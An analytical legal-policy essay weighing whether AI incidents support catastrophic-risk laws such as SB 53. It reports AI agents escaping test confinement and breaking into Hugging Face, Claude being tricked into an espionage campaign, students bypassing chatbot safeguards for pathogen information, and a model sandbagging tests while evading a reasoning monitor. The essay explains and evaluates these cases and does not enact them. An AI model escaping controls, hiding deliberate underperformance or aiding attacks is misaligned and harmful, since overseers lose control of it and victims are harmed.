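In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had tricked Claude by presenting the task as legitimate security work. Only a small number of the break-ins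 succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. It banned the accounts and told the affected organisations and the authorities.

Security specialists criticised the report mainly for what it left out. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish technical traces, such as the addresses and files the attackers used, so that others can check their own systems and confirm the account. Anthropic published none, named no victims and did not explain how it had calculated its 80% to 90% figure. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025) quoted Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected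 its announcement the day after publishing it. The announcement had said the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the AI had made thousands in total, often several per second.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it became law, so a challenger could argue that a supporter of the law had supplied evidence for it. But Meta, which had released models openly, had its own interest in the argument, and a company does not obviously profit from announcing that spies used its product. Anthropic also admitted facts that made the story less dramatic, notably that Claude had sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery.

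Nobody outside Anthropic has the records needed to verify its account. Hugging Face could confirm OpenAI's story from its own logs, but the organisations that Claude attacked have stayed anonymous. Even if a court accepted Anthropic's whole account, the campaign might not match SB 53's description of an unsupervised cyberattack, because Anthropic says people made the critical decisions. Anthropic also gave no figure for the harm, which is usual for spying because the loss is information.

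The Hugging Face intrusion has since made the report easier to believe. Tentler had doubted whether models could do such work at all, and in July 2026 agents did it with no human directing the attack. But those agents ran on much newer models, so the intrusion cannot prove what Claude did ten months earlier.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion entered lawmaking

California enacted SB 53 before any of these events became public, so they are not in that law's legislative record, and the state would have to introduce them during a lawsuit. Lawmakers writing new rules can include these events in the record from the start, and they took up the Hugging Face intrusion almost immediately.

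On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu presented the bill as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (quoted in Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

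The intrusion cannot have inspired the bill, though, because the draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The timing doesn't weaken the sponsors' case, since they had identified loss of control as a danger before the public had a large example of it. But a court would want to know whether the event supports the bill's particular remedy.

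The intrusion supports the remedy only in part. In June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but decided not to, so the problem was more poor judgment about a warning than the lack of a switch. A rule about monitoring and responding to alerts would fit that failure better. The aftermath supports the sponsors' case more, because OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after it looked into the alert on 19 July but did not find and shut down the last running version of that family of models until 29 July.

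California's Assembly took evidence next, at the 10 August hearing where the state's emergency office testified about SB 53's reporting threshold. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, Mission Local reported. The hearing came 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so legislators discussed the event without knowing about the missed warnings or seeing the transcripts. If the Legislature relies on the intrusion in a new law, it should add those documents to the record.

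The intrusion also changed the argument over SB 1047. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Wiener now says that events have proved the bill's critics wrong. The intrusion does refute critics who thought that models could not escape their developers' control, but not those who thought that models would not cause mass casualties. Two of the letter's signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill.

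Two groups of state attorneys general have cited the breach as a reason for concern. On 3 August, a group of 15 led by Iowa's Brenna Bird accused OpenAI of playing it down. They told the company to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In late September, 26 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, wrote to Congress asking for immediate federal regulation. Only Oklahoma's joined both groups, which together cover 40 jurisdictions.

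The September letter also cites the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) summarises the letter as saying that the agents' actions would probably have been crimes if a human had committed them, which resembles SB 53's wording about crimes. The attorneys general asked for government-led investigations of incidents, with public findings. Investigators would then not need a company's invitation, a requirement that limited METR. The attorneys general also asked Congress not to override state laws.

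Parts of the letter go beyond the evidence. According to the Illinois summary, the agents' behaviour was "a direct result" of how developers train them. OpenAI wrote only that rewarding similar cheating during training "may have contributed", and METR had agreed not to investigate the question. A court would probably treat the letter as advocacy and look instead at the companies' reports behind it, especially because three of the attorneys general who signed would have to defend their own states' frontier AI laws.

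## Whether smaller incidents show a risk of catastrophe

A state that cites the Hugging Face intrusion to defend SB 53 is asking a court to infer a risk of disaster from a minor event. Some observers made that inference within days. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) suggested that utilities, hospitals and financial firms could face greater risk as more capable systems arrive. A company challenging the law would answer that the intrusion is evidence only of a risk of break-ins at software companies.

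A few smaller AI incidents are evidence of a risk of catastrophe, but most are not. Engineers in other dangerous industries have spent decades learning to tell the two kinds apart, and their method works for AI too, though much less precisely.

### Why small harms may not predict large ones

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics, argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. They call a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system, one that acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth in 2032 was speculative in this sense, because astronomers put it at about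 2% in early 2025 and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to settle it.

Their argument implies that catastrophes would have different causes from everyday AI failures. Organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so if it took orders too literally, they would shut it down long before it controlled anything dangerous. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, nobody would put it in charge of a factory. On this view, a long list of small failures may even show that this screening is working.

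The sample is also biased because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the AI Incident Database depends on news coverage. It also has few incidents from before a model's release. MIT's tracker of the same entries shows that these never made up more than a few percent of a year's incidents. Yet pre-release incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, are the evidence that matters most for loss of control. Their scarcity in the database could make the danger look smaller than it is, but a state cannot prove that by citing a database that has so few of them.

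Even when small and large harms share a cause, frequent small harms may not mean that catastrophic ones are likely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes 1,000 incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million. If each tenfold rise in the cost threshold leaves a tenth as many incidents, about one a year will reach $1 billion. If it leaves a hundredth as many, one will reach $1 billion about every thousand years. Data on the smaller incidents could show which pattern holds among them, but not whether it continues up to a billion dollars. Seismologists can extrapolate this way because the same movement of rock produces small and large earthquakes, but nobody has shown that AI harms work like that. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, but adds that "none involves a digital demon that kills us all".

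These doubts helped defeat SB 1047. The members of Congress who called its concerns "hypothetical" also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. In a more careful veto message, Newsom agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but insisted that any solution rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities are heading (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He was asking for evidence of a trend, which a list of past harms does not provide.

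### The cost of waiting for proof

Other scholars reply that demanding proof first can make it harder to get. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that existing evidence is biased towards what companies choose to reveal and what researchers can easily measure. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the episode.

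Casper and colleagues also set three quotations side by side and invite readers to guess their sources, which are a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047. The quotations sound very similar, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the letter. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence, whereas the members of Congress were pointing out that there was no evidence of an AI catastrophe.

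Damage to the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer match. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases used in spray cans would cause it. The United States banned most of those uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The government had acted on a forecast that turned out to be right. But other scientists could check the chemistry behind that forecast in a laboratory, and forecasts of AI catastrophe have no basis as solid as that.

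The same difficulty affects an argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's legislators used when they wrote SB 53. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. That is true because physicists understand chain reactions very well. Bommasani and colleagues call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature, so their example shows that a forecast can be sufficient evidence but doesn't establish that a forecast of AI catastrophe is.

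They are more persuasive when they rely on the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chairs. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), does not remove the dilemma. It drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), it found the trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain" even as evidence of its effects accumulates. It came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

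That intrusion and similar events changed some of the sceptics' views. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, which they now treat as an urgent risk because agents can hack on their own. But they still reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and they want governments to identify particular dangers and address each one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with their earlier essay at a more basic level, denying that anyone can set aside a category of "speculative" risk and give it lower priority.

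### How much one incident should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, clarifies what the two sides are arguing about. It multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a judge starts by giving a 2% chance to the claim that frontier models will cause a catastrophe within some period unless developers do more to prevent it. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) The odds are 2 to 98. If an incident is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 6 to 98, and the probability rises to 6 ÷ 104, or 5.8%. If the incident is only 1.1 times as likely, the odds become 2.2 to 98 and the probability rises to 2.2%.

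An incident of the stronger kind nearly triples the judge's estimate, though the judge still thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. The estimate barely changes after an incident of the weaker kind. Cases of lawyers citing invented cases are of the weaker kind, because chatbots would produce false citations whether or not anyone could ever use AI to kill people.

The likelihood ratio for the Hugging Face intrusion depends on what else could explain it. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many cybersecurity practitioners blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions. If a careless company would have had such a breakout anyway, the event is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, and its ratio is close to 1. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented it, but they think controlling increasingly capable agents is still an unsolved problem. If they are right,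 the ratio is above 1, though nobody can measure by how much.

Many weak incidents together add less evidence than multiplying their ratios suggests, because the incidents are not independent. If they were, ten incidents with a ratio of 1.1 would raise the judge's 2% to about 5%, less than one incident with a ratio of 3 would, and a hundred would raise it to more than 99%, which is absurd. Once everyone knows that criminals use AI for fraud, another fraud is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so its ratio is practically 1. The break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models add more than that, but they are weaker evidence than the first break-in, since the three companies build and test their models in similar ways.

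Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the starting figure. They argue that forecasters of AI risk have neither past cases to count, as an insurer does for car crashes, nor a precise model, as a poker player does for a deck of cards. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The stronger incident would have raised the judge's estimate to only 0.06% if the judge had started at 0.02%, and to 43% if the judge had started at 20%.

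This is a good reason for a state not to quote a probability of catastrophe in court. It matters less for the likelihood ratio, which the lawyers can debate without agreeing on an initial probability. They only have to ask whether the incident would have happened even if the danger were not real.

### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

A developer relying on *Edenfield* would argue that years of use without a catastrophe count against the law. How much those years should count depends on how rare the feared catastrophe is.

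Suppose 50 models have each been in use for two years, making 100 model-years with no catastrophe. If each model had a yearly chance *p* of causing one, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 3% per model per year. Statisticians' rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without an event.

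With 50 models in use, a yearly risk of 3% per model would mean a 78% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year. The clean record does not suggest that the risk is anywhere near that high, but it can't rule out a risk of that size. The developer would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000 per model-year.

The record still has some value as evidence. If the claim that the judge considered 2% likely meant a yearly risk of 1% per model, a clean record over 100 model-years would be 37% likely, and the judge should lower the estimate to about 0.7%. If the claim meant a yearly risk of 0.1%, a clean record would be 90% likely, and the estimate would fall only to 1.8%. Years without disaster are therefore much stronger evidence against frequent catastrophes than against rare ones.

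### How other industries read small failures

The belief that small accidents predict large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he reported that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle, and many have concluded that preventing the small accidents at its base would also prevent the serious ones.

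Later safety specialists found serious problems with Heinrich's ratio. Fred Manuele, one of the best-known critics, could not find the records behind it. Heinrich was also describing repeated accidents of the same kind, such as one worker slipping many times in the same place, not everything that goes wrong in a factory. Since the early 1990s, recorded injury rates in American workplaces have fallen much faster than death rates, which should not happen if the two always move together.

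In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker reported in January 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions. But those rates mostly measured slips, strains and similar accidents, and a refinery can prevent nearly all of these while its pressure systems deteriorate.

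The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the same part of the refinery had had at least eight serious releases of flammable vapour in roughly the previous ten years. Most of them formed a cloud near the ground that a spark could have ignited. Although these releases injured few people or none, they were much better evidence of a coming explosion than minor injuries such as sprained ankles, however numerous.

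The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes this distinction by calculation. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the problem within about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues in writing that the mistake could happen again. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was running at nearly full power. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

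The Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that year. Its analysts use a mathematical model of a plant that shows which combinations of failures would damage the core. After an incident, they mark the failed equipment in the model and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. They generally call an event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

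Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident again in 2002, when inspectors found that acid had corroded through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, so the incident would not appear in a count of injuries. The Commission's analysts estimated the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. On several flights before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Because the seals had burned only a third of the way to the point of failure, NASA managers said they had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something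 was happening that NASA did not understand. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

Casper and colleagues cite Challenger's nine earlier launches to show how success can mislead. Before the accident, the whole shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the calculation used above, 24 safe flights are consistent with a risk as high as 12% per flight. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

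### When an AI incident counts as a precursor

With both the refinery's vapour releases and the stuck valve, but not the sprained ankles, something meant to prevent the disaster had already failed. An incident therefore counts as a precursor to a particular catastrophe when it defeats at least one barrier that the catastrophe would also have to pass.

A simple model shows why. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a catastrophe can happen only if four barriers fail, and experts think each would fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets through all four. If an incident then shows that one barrier fails half the time, the chance per attempt rises to one in 2,000, five times the earlier estimate. With 1,000 attempts a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe would rise from about 10% to about 39%. An incident that defeats none of the four barriers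 doesn't change these estimates, however much harm it does.

The test can only be applied to a specific catastrophe, because different catastrophes have different barriers. It also requires that the barrier was in operation. OpenAI had removed the filters that normally block hacking, so the agents' success is not evidence of how well those filters work. It is evidence about the confinement, because OpenAI writes that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet".

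| Event | Barrier defeated | Catastrophe with the same barrier | What still stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Confinement during testing, the staff's response to an alert, and the victim's defences | An unsupervised attack on a hospital network or power grid | The defences of those targets, and safety systems that limit physical damage |
| Spying campaign reported by Anthropic | Claude's training to refuse harmful requests | A large cyberattack that people direct | Anthropic's monitoring, and the defences that stopped most of the break-ins |
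| Binance theft | Controls on an internal AI tool | Another theft of a billion dollars or more | Nothing, since the loss happened, but AI's contribution is in dispute |
| Lawyers citing invented cases | None that matters | None | Every barrier |

The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest precursor of the four, and Feynman's objection applies to it too. The damage was small mainly because the agents were looking for information about how a test was scored. No safeguard stopped them before they finished. If the controls had caught them during the intrusion, the event would have been partly reassuring.

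Kapoor and Narayanan still find some reassurance in the 2026 incidents. They think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", roughly that AI's dangers will grow gradually, because the agents were caught while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They may be right, but the evidence is selective because the record would not include agents that hid their actions well.

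The hypothesis that dangers grow gradually also helps a state, which needs to show that small incidents are early versions of larger ones. It does weaken the case for drastic action now, because it implies that there will be time to respond.

Biological attacks face different barriers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, identified four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. They may have made the necessary knowledge easier to get, but the students did not have to obtain materials, work successfully in a laboratory or release anything. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that much of the information is already online. The exercise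 is a precursor only if the chatbots told the students something they could not easily have found elsewhere. SB 53's exclusion for public information would also require this.

The nuclear regulator's method uses a detailed model of each plant, which no AI regulator has, and plant operators must report far more than AI developers do. Nobody has an agreed list of the barriers between an AI agent and a catastrophe, let alone the probability that each will fail. An expert witness could explain which barriers failed in an incident and which held, but could not honestly put the probability of catastrophe at a figure such as 6 in 1,000.

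Barriers can also fail together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a safety-engineering approach that treats accidents as failures of control across a system of people and machines. OpenAI's missed warning fits that approach well. If staff trust the confinement, they may be slower to act on an alert that it has failed, so both barriers are more likely to fail together than multiplying their separate failure probabilities suggests. A state's expert should therefore describe how the organisation behaved as well as which software flaws the agents exploited.

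### What this means for lighter and heavier laws

Much of the disagreement about evidence disappears once we specify which law the evidence has to support. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Food regulators, for instance, ban some ingredients and require only a label for the rest. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue the opposite for process rules, because these cost less and produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents.

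Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures, including incident reporting, transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, because these would help whether or not their view of AI is right. They oppose licences for building powerful models and bans on releasing model weights because they think these would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society more fragile. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, interprets them as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws, with SB 1047 as the example. A state defending SB 53 could therefore cite the best-known scholars on its critics' side in support of the law's main tools.

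A rough calculation shows why a law's burden matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a law would remove a tenth of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the law's expected benefit is $20 million. If an incident raises that chance to 5.8%, the benefit rises to $58 million. A $5 million reporting system would be worthwhile before or after the incident, but a $40 million programme of audits would be worthwhile only after it. A ban that removed all the risk but cost $5 billion in lost benefits would not be worthwhile even then.

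Those figures are invented, and the result for the ban depends heavily on how large the catastrophe might be. If it could kill millions of people, a ban might pass the same test at 2%. Supporters of a ban therefore have to prove severity as well as probability, and an incident that injured nobody is weak evidence of severity. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation altogether, partly because the downsides of acting are as uncertain as those of not acting.

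The distinction between process and substance can mislead a state when a rule regulates speech. Casper and colleagues focus on how much a rule costs developers, but courts in First Amendment cases consider how much it burdens speech. A requirement to keep test agents off the internet may be expensive, yet it regulates conduct. Requiring developers to publish a forecast of catastrophic risk is cheap for them but compels speech, and after *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* a court might apply strict scrutiny. The state could then need better evidence for the forecast requirement than for the more expensive limit on test agents.

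For a duty to report incidents, a few good precursors should be enough to show a real problem under intermediate scrutiny, because the state needs to show only that barriers sometimes fail and that officials would not otherwise hear about it. A rule on containment or monitoring needs evidence that those particular barriers are weak, and the Hugging Face intrusion supplies some. A licensing scheme or a ban on releasing models would need evidence that milder rules could not keep the remaining barriers from failing, which no incident so far provides.

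A legislature could also pass a heavier rule now that would apply only if the evidence arrives. Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed something similar in 2024, asking for a blueprint that matches possible findings or harms to policy responses. Casper and colleagues thought the proposal too vague and noted that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Transformer compared it to "if-then commitments", under which a developer that finds a certain ability in its model must have certain safeguards in place. Such a law would be easier to defend in court because its burden would begin only when there was evidence to justify it. But it would depend on testing for the ability, and developers currently do most of that testing themselves.

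## Developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and report the results in system cards, documents that accompany new models and also describe their safeguards. Unlike incidents, these tests can show what a model can do before anyone comes to harm, because skilled people try to get the most out of it. But each company chooses its own tests, sets its own pass marks and decides what the scores mean. Several of the best-known findings are weaker than they sound, because the company concluded only that it could not rule out a danger.

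### How a company reaches a finding

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its biology tests on the model are a good example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the steps.

OpenAI started with a threat scenario, an account of who might misuse the model and how. In the main scenario, a novice tries to make a known pathogen. OpenAI has written three detailed versions, with different pathogens and attackers, but does not publish them because they might help a real attacker. It then asked where such a novice would get stuck. It hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge gained by doing experiments and the ability to work out why one has failed.

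A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Asking novices to make a pathogen would be unsafe, so companies use proxy tasks, harmless exercises that need some of the same skills. OpenAI gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared its scores with reference scores based on experts' answers.

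| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column is there because a low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse many dangerous questions, which lowers its score without reducing what it knows. On the tacit-knowledge test, counting refusals as right raised Astra's score from 63.33% (38 of 60) to 90% (54 of 60), so OpenAI in effect credited it with 16 answers it never gave in full. With refusals counted as right, Astra beat the expert mark on three of the four tests instead of two.

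Companies use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability in testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven of 12 companies commit to it in their policies. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of Astra that does not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

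A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it sandbags of its own accord, but it weakens any finding that a model is not dangerous.

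Beating experts on a written test does not show that a novice with the model could do an expert's work. A trial with a control group comes closer to showing this. In one trial, reported in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, small groups of people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The trial measured directly how much the model helped, but only with a plan on paper.

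Finally, the company decides what the results mean. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and senior management decides. Based on the three scores above the marks, OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. Outsiders know little about how these discussions go or even who takes part. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

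### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

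In cybersecurity, High means roughly that a model removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) at every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

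Anthropic has changed its rules much more often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is the fifth version of this year. Its thresholds include:

- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- AI that can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new one, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse;
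- AI that an organisation relies on so heavily, and that is capable enough of deception, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely;
- AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times their cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic defines doubling the pace as fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if the effective computing power behind AI would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that year to meet the definition. None of these four thresholds specifically concerns hacking, which matters for Anthropic's findings about its Claude Mythos models.

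Anthropic has also changed the commitments attached to its thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

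Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs early-warning tests as models approach a level and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), applies some safeguards before they reach it. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas of risk. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports these additions but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

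When a company announces that a model has crossed one of these thresholds, it is applying its own definition, not a legal one. Anthropic states in a footnote to its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and that it deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. SB 53's threshold is far lower, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the statute without reaching the harms Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic can also change its own thresholds, as it did for new biological weapons in May 2026. A finding that a model fell short of that threshold in April may therefore not mean the same thing as one in June.

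### Measured results, precautions and forecasts

In its 1994 *Turner* decision, the Supreme Court required the government to show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". The companies' statements about dangerous abilities differ greatly in value under that standard. Some are reports of what a model did in a test. Others are reports that the company could not show a model was safe and took precautions, or predictions of what the next model will be able to do.

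Most of the famous announcements are precautions:

| Date | Model and danger | What the company concluded | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biological and chemical weapons | It could not rule out that the model needed the third safety level | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | It would treat the model as High without definitive evidence | Precaution |
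| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | It would treat the model as High without definitive evidence | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, hacking | It could not rule out Critical | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, hacking | It believed that the model met the Critical threshold | Conclusion from measured results |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra, biology | It would treat the model as High | Precaution |

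Developers often take precautions because of how they wrote their rules. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let the company use its ordinary second-level safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had shown this for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4, so it applied its third safety level without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. That level included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and software that screens conversations for help with weapons. OpenAI similarly said in 2025 and early 2026 that it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, or that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyberattacks from beginning to end.

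Applying stronger safeguards as a precaution is sensible company policy, but it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer does so whenever it sees at least a one-in-five chance that a model has crossed the line. Among models with exactly a one-in-five chance, four out of five would not have crossed it. The developer would still be right to act each time, but its announcements would not each be proof of a dangerous ability, and a court would be wrong to treat them that way.

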